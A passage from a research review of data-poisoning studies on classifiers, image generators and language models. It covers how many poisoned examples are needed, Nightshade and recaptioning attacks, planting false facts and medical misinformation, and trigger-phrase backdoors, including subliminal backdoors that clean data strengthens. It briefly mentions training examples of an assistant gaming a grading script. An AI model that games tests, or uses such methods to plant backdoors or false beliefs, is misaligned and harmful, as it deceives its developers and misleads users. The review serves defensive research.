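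The smallest groups are still an exception, since none of the ratios tested had much effect on them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models did not generalize the wrong label across those groups. This may depend on how a researcher defines the group. Jagielski and colleagues successfully attacked groups that were also small, often with fewer than 200 poisons, but many of these were clusters of examples that a network already represented as similar. Attacks on clusters did more damage than attacks on annotated groups in most of their comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 33 points when the clusters were based on a network's last layer, against 19 when they were based on raw pixels. Varying the number of clusters from 50 to 400, which changes the size of each one, made little difference.

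How directly the inputs show a group's defining features may matter for the same reason. For groups making up about 3% of the training set, the largest models lost up to 80 points on UCI Adult but only about 35 on CivilComments and 25 on CelebA. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that this is because UCI Adult includes traits such as education as inputs, while a model trained on CelebA must infer hair colour or age from a photograph.

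Having few clean examples therefore makes a group easy to poison only if the model can treat that group separately from similar data. When a model lumps a rare group together with a common one, the common group's clean examples make the rare group harder to poison.

### Nightshade and concept sparsity

Shan and colleagues tested the hypothesis on image generators in their 2023 paper on Nightshade. They first measured how often concepts appear in LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of about 600 million captioned images. Over 92% of the concepts they examined each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions, though 0.04% is still about 240,000 images.

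They then trained a generator from scratch on data with an average of about 2,260 clean examples per concept, and added poisoned examples that paired images of one thing with captions naming another. Human judges found that the attack succeeded 82% of the time with 500 poisoned examples (about 22% of the average number of clean examples per concept) and 98% of the time with 1,000 (about 44%).

Nightshade itself uses optimised images. They still look to a person like correct examples of their captions, but the features that the model extracts from them resemble those of a different concept. Optimisation reduced the required number of poisoned images to about 100, or roughly 4% of the clean examples per concept in the generator trained from scratch.

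Shan and colleagues tested scaling most directly, by varying the amount of clean data related to the target. The number of optimised poisons needed rose linearly with that data, at about 2% of it. This supports the strong form of the claim, with the denominator including related concepts as well as the target, because the number would have stayed the same if only the absolute count mattered. At that rate, 100 poisons would correspond to about 5,000 related clean examples, which is compatible with 2,260 direct examples if related captions add about as many again.

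A proportional relationship does not determine how large the constant is. Attacks on classifiers needed ratios of around one, simple mislabelling in the generator needed between a fifth and a half, and optimised images needed a few hundredths. These ratios do not rank the methods, because the experiments also differed in task and in how they defined success. But they show why the ratio measured for one attack cannot serve as a general safety margin.

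Shan and colleagues also compared 15 concepts of varying density and found that attacks were more successful against the sparser ones, as the hypothesis predicts. Semantic frequency, which also counts related words, predicted success better than the frequency of the word alone. Fifteen concepts is a small sample, and a concept's frequency may correlate with other properties, such as how varied its images are. Still, the result agrees with the classifier experiments in showing that clean examples of a concept's neighbours help to protect it.

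### Spread to related concepts

When Shan and colleagues poisoned one concept, the damage also spread to related ones, so an attack on "dog" affected "puppy". A prompt that replaced the targeted word with a synonym could therefore still produce the wrong picture. One would expect this if related words share part of their representation in the model, and the poison changes that part.

People cannot always tell which concepts a model will treat as related. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023) studied attacks that make a generator produce unsafe images in response to harmless prompts, such as a request for a photo of a cat. It tested cats, dogs, trucks and aeroplanes, and found effects on all of them, including concepts that seem to people to have little in common with the target. To explain this, the study generated 100 images for each prompt with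 the original model and used another model to measure how similar they were. It identified this conceptual similarity as an important cause of the attack's spread to other concepts.

An attacker who wants to change only one concept would not want this spread, which also makes the attack easier to notice. The spread also complicates the poison-to-concept ratio. If 100 poisons shift a group of related concepts, dividing 100 by the number of clean examples of a single word overstates how many poisons each affected concept received.

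When many concepts are poisoned at once, the damage can spread well beyond neighbouring concepts, even to ones that seem independent when only one is poisoned. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, studied cases in which many simultaneous attacks left a generator unable to produce meaningful images even for unpoisoned prompts. They describe training as aligning text with visual features. As poisons introduce more contradictions, this alignment becomes harder to learn, and the model increasingly maps ordinary prompts to meaningless images. They report that extensive experiments confirmed this explanation.

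### Old data and new data

The result that fits the hypothesis least well comes from generators that had already finished their main training, on an average of about 986,000 clean examples per concept. Shan and colleagues updated these models on 100,000 new samples and added mislabelled images to the update. Between 750 and 1,000 of these simple poisons were enough for the attack to succeed.

| Training | Clean examples per concept | Simple poisons | Poison-to-concept ratio | Outcome |
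|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | about 2,260 | 500 | 22% | 82% success by human rating |
| From scratch | about 2,260 | 1,000 | 44% | 98% success by human rating |
| Update of a pretrained model | about 986,000, seen before the update | 750 to 1,000 | about 0.1% | successful attack |

The number of clean examples increased more than 400-fold, but the number of poisons needed hardly changed. If the ratio of poisons to clean examples over the model's whole training history determined success, an attack on a pretrained model would have needed about 217,000 to 434,000 simple poisons.

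One possible explanation is that density in the latest training data matters more than density over the model's lifetime. This is an inference, because the comparison is between different models and did not vary old and new data separately. It is plausible because an update repeatedly adjusts the model to fit the new samples, while the old ones no longer influence those adjustments. Neural networks can lose earlier learning when they train on something new, a long-known effect called catastrophic forgetting.

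A rough calculation suggests this cannot be the whole explanation. A concept with 986,000 examples among 600 million makes up about 0.16% of the data. If it was equally common in the update, about 160 of the 100,000 new samples were clean examples of it. At the ratios that worked in the model trained from scratch, between 36 and 73 poisons would have been enough. The attack took more than ten times as many, though hundreds of times fewer than those ratios would require if all the clean examples from earlier training counted equally. Earlier training may therefore give some protection, but much less per example than clean data in the current update.

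Another possible explanation is that the poisons' share of the new data, between 0.75% and 1% of the update, mattered more than their ratio to clean examples. Pretraining may also have made the attack easier, because a model that can already generate cats and dogs only has to link one of them to a different word. But pretraining makes correct labels easier to learn too, so this explanation works only if the update contains few clean examples of the target.

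An experiment could decide between these accounts by varying only the number of clean examples of the target in the update, while keeping the pretrained model and the size of the update fixed. If recent density determines how hard a concept is to poison, the number of poisons needed should rise in step with the number of clean examples. A concept with a million examples in earlier training data could then become as easy to poison as a rare one whenever a developer updates the model on data that rarely mentions it.

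### What later work found

Nightshade has since worked in a test by another group, though its effect depended on the model. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes further training a pretrained generator on 10,000 images from LAION-Aesthetic, with varying proportions of Nightshade samples. Generators of this type use an encoder to compress each image before learning from it. With the standard encoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, even low proportions of poisoned samples easily corrupted the model. With an encoder designed to be less sensitive to small changes in an image, the model resisted the poisoning. The data were the same in both cases, so concept density alone cannot predict the number of poisoned samples needed.

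Developers now prepare captions differently, which has weakened the simpler attack. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included some of Nightshade's creators, surveyed 13 image generators. Since OpenAI released DALL-E 3 in 2023, every generator whose developer disclosed its labelling method had used a vision-language model, which describes images in text, to caption its training images. Such a model replaces a wrong caption with a correct one, so the 500 to 1,000 mislabelled images in the original experiment would probably have little effect on such a generator.

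Nightshade's optimised images avoid this problem because their captions are already correct. But Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to know how the target model represents images, and samples made for one model are likely to have little effect on others. An attacker who does not know which model will train on the images may therefore need more than 100 of them, or may fail.

Recaptioning also created a new weakness, so single concepts remained vulnerable. Wu and colleagues altered images so that the captioning model described them wrongly, which put mislabelled pairs back into the training data. Attacks on single concepts succeeded in 94% to 99% of cases across Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX. For example, a request for a cow produced sunflowers. These poisons were more potent than ordinary images with wrong captions. The attack also worked on commercial captioning services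 from Google and Microsoft, succeeding more than 73% of the time. Basic image transformations disrupted most of the alterations, but the researchers could adapt the attack to survive them, and a stronger defence made the captions worse.

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that identified 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones, and that could also remove the alterations. They trained it on examples they made with the publicly available Nightshade tool. A developer who uses the detector can stop nearly all Nightshade images from counting towards the number an attacker needs, however rare the concept. However, it may not recognize images poisoned by an unpublished method.

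## Are rare facts easier to overwrite in language models?

A language model can learn many facts only from documents that state them, so obscure facts should be among the easiest things to poison. The most direct comparison of obscure and well-known facts suggests that obscure ones are easier to poison, but by much less than a proportional rule would predict.

### Well-known and obscure topics

Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, compared ten pairs of topics, each with one well-known and one obscure topic from the same field. One pair was the chipmaker Nvidia and its much less famous counterpart Lattice Semiconductor. The poisons were true texts with one detail changed, such as a date, a place or a name. One text gave Nvidia's founding year as 1990 instead of 1993. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model released in 2024, on questions and answers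 containing the error, then asked it about that detail many times. They measured added error, the share of wrong answers after the attack minus the share before it.

With 200 poisons, error rose by 34.9 percentage points on well-known topics and 53.6 on obscure ones. The same damage took about 40% fewer poisons on obscure topics. The attack on well-known topics hardly affected the model's general ability, lowering its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 68.3 to 67.6.

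Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 or 99 clean samples of Wikipedia text for every poisoned sample. The clean text weakened the attack, but obscure topics still suffered more. The results are reported only as plots, which show that at 99:1 the added error was at most about 20 points for well-known topics and about 35 for obscure ones. Little of the Wikipedia text can have been about the targeted topics, so it lowered the share of poison without adding many clean examples of the concepts under attack.

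In a comparison of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 models, the versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters were more vulnerable than those with 70 or 72 billion. Models compressed through pruning (removing parameters) and distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) were also more vulnerable than the originals. Both differences were greater for obscure topics.

| Result at 200 poisons | Well-known topics | Obscure topics |
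|---|---|---|
| Added error, Llama 3.1 8B | 34.9 points | 53.6 points |
| Extra damage in smaller models, relative to larger ones | 37.2% | 63.6% |
| Extra damage in compressed models, relative to the originals | 17.6% | 25.5% |

The compressed models had fewer parameters than the originals (8 billion versus 15 billion in one comparison), so these results do not separate the effect of compression from the effect of size. The effect of size is also the opposite of what Gupta and colleagues found in classifiers, where larger models suffered more on average.

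### Redundancy and association

Peng and colleagues offer two explanations for why well-known facts are harder to overwrite. A model trained on a fact many times may store it in several partly independent places, so a poison that alters one copy leaves others intact. Related facts may also help the model retrieve the original one. For example, what it has learned about Nvidia's products and rivals may help it retrieve the company's founding date, even after training has disturbed the stored date.

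The evidence for redundancy is indirect. It comes from the results on size and compression, on the reasoning that fewer parameters leave less room for spare copies. Peng and colleagues did not look for copies inside the models, and large and small models differ in many other ways. It is also unclear from the hypothesis which topics should suffer most in a small model. The damage rose more for obscure topics, which Peng and colleagues take to mean that redundancy matters more for those. But if only well-known facts have spare copies, shrinking a model should harm those facts most.

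In their tests of association, poisoning a well-known topic together with a well-known neighbour, such as Nvidia with its rival AMD, damaged the first topic 26.1% more than poisoning it alone. The damage was also 23.5% greater than when they paired the topic with an unrelated one, such as pandas, so the extra poisons alone do not explain the increase. Obscure topics showed no such effect.

Damage also spread between well-known topics. When errors about Nvidia rose by about 42 points, errors about AMD rose by about 15. When the target was obscure, errors about neighbouring topics rose by less than 7.5 points, even when errors about the target itself rose by about 65 points.

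These results are good evidence that models link well-known topics to one another. They are weaker evidence that the links protect those topics, since the same links could spread damage between them. A cleaner test would compare facts that appear equally often in training but have different numbers of connections to other facts.

The survey by Badhe and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation, that models store rare facts weakly. The average training signal for a fact is proportional to its frequency. A model also represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so their representations overlap. Theoretical work cited in the survey finds that rare features bear most of the resulting interference. A single, weakly stored copy of a rare fact might be easy to overwrite, whether or not well-known facts have extra copies or related facts that protect them.

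### What the gap implies about scaling

If obscure topics need 40% fewer poisons, well-known topics need about 1.7 times as many. That difference is small given how much more famous Nvidia is than Lattice. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia appears in 100 times as many pretraining documents as Lattice. If the number of poisons needed were proportional to the number of clean examples, an attack on Nvidia would need 100 times as many poisons as one on Lattice.

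The timing of the attack may explain much of this. Peng and colleagues added the poisons during fine-tuning, when the model was no longer training on its pretraining data. In the undiluted runs, no correct statements of the altered fact competed with the poisons, whichever topic was the target. If only the current training data mattered, obscure and well-known topics should have been equally easy to poison. The result is much closer to equal difficulty than to the hundredfold difference. Shan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned image generators that had already finished their main training. Earlier exposure seems to give well-known facts some protection, but the experiment does not show how many poisons an attacker would need during pretraining, when correct and false statements compete directly.

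Another weakness is that Peng and colleagues measured popularity by Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which reflect how often people look up a subject, not how many training documents mention it. Even an exact count of documents about Nvidia would not show how many of them give its founding date. The study also compared only ten pairs of topics, and added error includes any wrong answer, not just the planted one. The comparisons did not include a control model fine-tuned on true statements about the same topics, which would have shown how much of the error came from fine-tuning itself.

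Other researchers have developed tools for a better test. *LMEnt* (2025) presents a method for finding passages in pretraining data that mention a given entity. The method finds more of them than a search for the entity's name, including for rare entities. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes adding or removing documents relevant to a fact during pretraining. Adding them consistently promoted learning of the fact and removing them suppressed it, but neither guaranteed the result. *Layer of Truth* (2025) controls the ratio of false to true statements of the same fact during continued pretraining.

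With these methods, an experimenter could give otherwise similar facts 10, 100 or 1,000 true documents each and then measure how many false ones it takes to change the model's answer. The results could show whether the number of false documents needed rises in proportion to the number of true ones or more slowly.

### Damage to facts nobody targeted

Popular facts can also be more fragile than rare ones when an attack targets something else. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia, linking any two that share an entity. They measured a fact's popularity by how many facts in the network have the same answer, such as Paris.

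They then fine-tuned four models from the Qwen and Gemma families to give false answers to selected questions, using 150 question-and-answer pairs for each false fact, along with true material. They tested each model on facts up to five links away from the altered ones that it had previously answered correctly. In about 36% of roughly 139,000 pairs of an altered fact and a tested one, the model now answered the tested one incorrectly. All four models were more likely to make these errors on popular facts than on unpopular ones. Similar names could not explain most of the errors.

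This is compatible with the finding that obscure facts are easier to overwrite directly, because Zhang and colleagues measured damage to facts other than the target. It agrees with the spread from Nvidia to AMD, and suggests that links between popular facts can be a weakness even if they also offer some protection. The two experiments also chose facts differently. Zhang and colleagues tested each model only on facts it already got right, which excludes obscure facts the model had barely learned or not learned at all. Their measure of popularity also depends on the answer, so a question with a very popular answer may itself be obscure.

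### Medical misinformation in pretraining

All of these experiments changed models after pretraining. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) instead simulated an attack on pretraining data. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team is based, the researchers added AI-generated medical misinformation to the Pile, a widely used public training set. They measured how often the resulting models gave harmful answers about medicine.

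The attack made models far more likely to produce misinformation about the targeted topics and about other medical topics. The team then looked for the smallest amount of vaccine misinformation that had an effect. According to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica report, over 10% of answers contained wrong information when 0.01% of the training data was misinformation, and over 7% were still harmful at 0.001%.

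At the lower dose, 2,000 articles replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the team describing the effect as a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The 7% figure is a share of all answers, so it includes harmful answers that an unpoisoned model would also have given. The poisoned models did about as well as the control models on five medical benchmarks.

The poison-to-concept ratio was much higher than the 0.001% share. The 60 medical topics in the study had an average of well over 200,000 mentions each. If vaccines were typical, 2,000 articles would be a little under one for every 100 mentions. This ratio is rough, since one document may mention a topic many times, but it shows that a modest number of poisons can affect a topic that is not rare. The effect was also modest. Most answers remained harmless, whereas Peng and colleagues caused errors in a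 large share of answers about one detail.

The team did not compare rare and common diseases at the same dose, so the results do not show whether rarity made a topic more vulnerable. They also do not show how the number of poisoned articles needed grows with the training set. The team estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. This estimate scales up both the training data and the number of articles in the experiment by a factor of 20, so it assumes that the poisoned share of the data determines success. If the absolute number matters instead, as in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, the 2,000 articles used in the experiment might still be enough.

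### Facts that contradict much else

How hard a fact is to overwrite depends on how much else the false version contradicts, as well as on how many documents state the true one. A different law of gravity would contradict much of physics, while a different founding date for a minor company would contradict almost nothing else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how much such contradictions matter by planting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model. They wanted to find out whether safety researchers could use the method to control what models believe.

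They divided the facts into four classes:

- events after the end of the model's training data, which nothing in that data contradicts, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025
- earlier events that contradict the training data but not basic knowledge, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air
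- egregious errors, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law

For each fact, they usually fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated it as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact in its answers when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the fact resembled its representations of true facts. They call the combined result belief depth.

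Facts in the first three classes mostly passed the behavioural tests. The model kept to them even when told to disregard what it had recently been taught, and through four rounds of debate with another model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that false facts supplied in the prompt held up less well under such pressure than facts planted by training on documents.

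Training implanted egregious errors less robustly. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to separate planted falsehoods from true statements using a smaller model's internal activity. The classifiers detected most of the planted falsehoods, but missed those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

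Implausible facts also needed more data. The model typically started giving false answers after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, it mostly gave the false answer to direct questions about earlier events and subtle technical claims, but for egregious errors, adding more documents still made the training more effective. The best predictor of whether the training worked was the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer when choosing between it and the true one. This probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

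These numbers are not directly comparable with the 200 poisons used by Peng and colleagues, who changed one detail in a smaller model and only checked for wrong answers. Slocum and colleagues planted a detailed story and tested it in several ways. They also found that planted beliefs were at least as deep in larger models, while Peng and colleagues found larger models more resistant. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that thousands of documents may be enough for even a large model to learn a false fact well, whereas with 200 the limit may be how quickly the model stops giving the old answer.

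The results fit the association hypothesis, because the most deeply connected facts were the hardest to replace. But they don't separate association from frequency, since the true law of gravity is both connected to much of physics and very common in training data. The class with no contradicting data doesn't isolate the effect of rarity either. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events for it, so the false versions, in which the events did not happen, were already plausible given the model's earlier training.

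Models do not seem to reject a claim merely because it is false. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports experiments that trained models of up to about 3 billion parameters on contradictory data. When the false examples followed a single coherent rule, the models did not filter them out in any of the main settings.

### From false answers to wrong decisions

Training on false statements can change how language models answer direct questions about even very common facts. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight models on 1,000 false statements for each targeted country, such as the claim that the capital of France is Berlin. The models then gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. With 500 statements per country, two small Qwen models each still gave the true capital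 the higher probability in 15 of 33 cases.

The false fact had much less influence on decisions. Tian and Rizoiu devised a game in which a fixed program picks a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. With models trained on the false fact, the program picked the false capital 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on the same number of true statements. Other errors also rose. For Gemma 2 9B, correct picks fell by 26.4 points, from 88.1% to 61.7%, but picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points.

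An attack can therefore succeed by one measure and mostly fail by another. The opposite also happened in the tests with 500 statements, where many of the model's new picks of a false capital were for countries on which it still favoured the true answer when asked directly. The false statements had weakened its preference for the true answer without reversing it. The number of poisons needed to change a direct answer may overstate the number needed to cause some harm.

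Tian and Rizoiu found a similar pattern with real misinformation about a much less common subject, Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts had claimed more than 180 arrests for arson, although police had charged only 24 people over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. Of the 36 accounts of the fires it then wrote, 15 said there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. The models often still mentioned the arrests when they no longer gave the false number, so testing only for the number would have missed much of the effect.

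## Does adding clean data dilute a poison?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave conflicting results on whether adding clean data makes a fixed number of poisons less harmful. Extra clean data made almost no difference to a backdoor planted during pretraining, but it weakened models' memory of passages inserted into their training text. In a third set of experiments, it made a previously ineffective poison work.

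### The same 250 documents in small and large corpora

Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio a widely used rule recommends for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget, so the largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisons at random through each model's data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

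The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can't be measured at that stage, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger. They gave each model 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had visibly broken down.

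With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed in all of them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's data and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The attack therefore still worked when the poison's share of the data was more than 20 times smaller.

The number of poisons needed was not exactly constant. Anthropic, the AI company that did the work with two British institutes, published plots of the backdoor's strength against the number of poisons a model had seen. The two largest models began producing gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisons, and the smallest after about 150 to 250. When trained with 250 poisons, the smallest model also ended up with the weakest backdoor, which raised perplexity by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 in the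 two largest.

The main comparison increased model size and the amount of clean data together. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, which could have offset some of the dilution from the larger corpus. The runs on half and double the standard data avoid this problem because they varied the clean data fourfold while keeping model size fixed. The models still began producing gibberish after roughly the same number of poisoned examples. But a fourfold range is much narrower than the main comparison's twentyfold range, so the evidence that clean data alone makes no difference is weaker than the main result suggests.

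Souly and colleagues also ran tests on Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints (saved copies) from many points in training. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisons the model had seen, whatever the share.

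Three checkpoints already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text also received identical poisoned data. A batch is the group of examples that a model processes before each update to its parameters. The attack reached a high success rate on all three checkpoints after four fully poisoned batches, so four times as much earlier clean training gave no visible added protection.

The arrangement of the poisons had a smaller effect. When many of them fell into the same batch, the attack needed more poisons in total to succeed. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates containing poisons, so extra poisons within one update add less. They expect this to matter little in real training, where a few poisons would be spread over a very large corpus.

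The amount of clean data affected poisoning almost as little in fine-tuning as in pretraining. The equations fitted to the Pythia pretraining results had no term for dataset size, and those for fine-tuning had only a very weak one, the logarithm of a logarithm.

The largest corpus in these experiments was less than a twentieth the size of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models, or for more complex behaviours such as bypassing safety guardrails. Earlier researchers had found such behaviours harder to plant than gibberish output.

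### Clean data after the poisons stop

Clean data can also come after the poisons instead of being mixed with them. Souly and colleagues kept training the German-switching models on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more updates, and the success rate fell slowly. In one run they followed closely, it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates, so each equal drop took several times as much clean training as the one before.

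Every version of the backdoor started with a success rate of almost 100%, but the speed of the decline depended on how the poisons had been distributed. One version faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 updates. A backdoor's strength just after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last. The team did not propose a rule because they had only three versions to compare.

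### Repeated passages in a larger corpus

The clearest evidence for dilution comes from research on memorization. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text with added material, including passages from books and Wikipedia articles, biographies, chats and test questions. They randomly chose how many times each item appeared, up to 256, and removed existing documents that matched the insertions to keep those counts accurate. The insertions made up 0.08% of the 100-billion-token corpus and 0.016% of the 500-billion-token one.

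The main comparison changed only the size of the corpus, keeping the model and the number of copies of the inserted text fixed. On nearly all tests, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized that text less well than one trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers can reduce the memorization of sensitive text by diluting it in more data. If backdoors behaved the same way, a fixed number of poisoned examples should have less effect as corpora grow.

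Larger models memorized more from the same number of copies. One test used a model's prediction error to distinguish inserted passages from similar ones absent from its training data. For passages from little-read books that appeared 64 times among 500 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.996 and a 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This supports the suspicion that increasing model size and corpus size together, as Souly and colleagues did in their main comparison, can hide some dilution.

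The timing of the copies also mattered. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models, each with all the copies inserted during one half or one quarter of training. When the copies appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model trained on the same number of copies spread over the whole run. In saved checkpoints, memorization rose while copies were being inserted, peaked when they stopped, and then decayed.

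Wei and colleagues compared how easily models memorized passages from popular and obscure books, which bears directly on concept density. They expected passages from popular books to be easier to memorize because the rest of the corpus was more likely to discuss those books. They found no noticeable difference in the 1-billion-parameter models and only a slight one in the 8-billion-parameter models. However, they measured popularity by downloads and did not count how often each book came up in the training data.

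### A poison that works only when diluted

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean data strengthened a backdoor. Their main experiment used subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait by training on the outputs of another model built from the same original, even though those outputs have nothing to do with the trait. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers, so no training example included any German.

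They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these examples and asked it ordinary questions. It never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael. When they added 100,000 similar number lists, written for other users without the instruction about German, the model answered 72% of questions mentioning Michael in German. It still gave no German answers to questions with other names or no name.

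Longer training does not explain the change. A model trained on the 5,000 poisons alone for as many updates still gave no German answers, and one trained on 100,000 poisons answered in German at most 4% of the time. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate was zero when the examples were all clean or all poisoned. It peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them were poisons, though an independent repeat at that mixture averaged 36.7%.

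The effect also appeared without subliminal learning:

- *Bird names.* Fine-tuning on 600 answers that gave obsolete bird names made Qwen3-8B adopt a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to prompts with the trigger. Adding 20,000 answers with current names raised this to 71.9%. These rates are probably too high, because a human rater who checked 220 answers that the automatic judge had counted, all from a second model, confirmed only 55.5% of them.
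- *Gaming a test.* Some training examples showed an assistant satisfying a grading script instead of doing the task properly, under an instruction that openly asked for this. A model trained only on these gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the same instruction, against 4.3% for the original model. When four-fifths of the examples were ordinary answers under an ordinary instruction, the figure rose to 15.7%.
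- *Handwritten digits.* A small classifier learned from 500 mislabelled digits marked with a white patch. It extended the wrong label to 9.8% of marked digits of kinds that the attack had never mislabelled. After the team added 9,000 correctly labelled, unmarked digits of the mislabelled kinds, it did so for 60.5%.

Clean data had this effect only when it resembled the poisons but lacked both the trigger and the trait. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general questions and answers, the rate of German answers fell back to zero. When they replaced half the lists, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on which model had written the general answers. Similarly, adding more digits of the other kinds to the classifier's training data slightly lowered its error instead of raising it.

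The attack also needed a minimum number of poisons to work. With 100,000 clean examples, 400 poisons had no effect, 500 produced German answers 18% of the time, and 1,500 did so 70% of the time. Near this minimum, adding clean data did dilute the poison. With 500 poisons, the highest rates of German answers in two runs were 10% and 24% among 25,000 clean examples, but 0% and 2% among 200,000.

### How contrast can strengthen a trigger

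Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model whose two inputs represent the training task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger, such as the name Michael. Every poison contains both, so the poisons alone do not determine which of them goes with the trait.

Let the full strength of the trait be 1. The student model attributes a part t of it to the task and a part g to the trigger. Leaving out random noise, training chooses the t and g that make this sum as small as possible:

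n_p(1 − t − g)² + (a + q·n_c)t² + c·g²

The first term is the error on the n_p poisons, which is zero when t and g add up to 1. The terms with a and c penalise moving away from the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task affects the model's internal activity far more than a single name does, so a smaller adjustment is enough. The remaining term, q·n_c·t², is the error on the n_c clean examples, which contain the task but not the trait. Here q ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poisons exactly except for the trigger.

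Without clean data, the poisons determine only the sum of t and g, and the penalties determine how it is divided. The penalty is smaller for attributing the trait to the task, so the trigger's part is at most a/(a + c). With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, that is about 3%. The student has in effect learned to associate the trait with number lists. An ordinary question contains no number list, so it brings out almost none of the trait, even when it mentions Michael.

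Each matching clean example then makes this solution more costly, because the student would wrongly expect the trait in every clean number list. The cost of attributing the trait to the task rises from a to a + q·n_c, and the student shifts it to the trigger instead. Solving for g gives the part of the trait that appears when an ordinary question contains the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

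With 5,000 poisons and perfectly matching clean data, L rises from 3% with no clean examples to 63% with 5,000 and 76% with 100,000. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%. No amount of clean data can raise L above 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 77% for 5,000 poisons and 25% for 500. Because this limit falls with fewer poisons, the account also predicts a minimum number of poisons.

Measurements inside the models agree with this account. An instruction to answer in German shifts a model's internal activity in a particular direction, and Clarke and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had shifted it in that same direction. In a model trained only on poisons, the shift was small for every name, at 100 units for Michael and an average of 51 for the others. In a model trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 units for Michael, while the activity for other names moved in an almost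 unrelated direction.

The equation implies that poisons alone can never teach the backdoor, but Gemma 3 4B, another small open model, learned it from about 50,000 poisons without any clean data. The equation also leaves out batches, so it cannot explain why dilution returned when there were few poisons. Apart from the digit classifier, all the experiments fine-tuned one of two small language models, and none tested pretraining.

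### What the clean data has to say about the target

The three sets of experiments differed in more than their results.

| | Souly and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | Clarke and colleagues, main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Pretraining | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
| Inserted material | Documents linking a new trigger to gibberish | Ordinary passages, facts and test questions | Number lists from a model told to answer in German |
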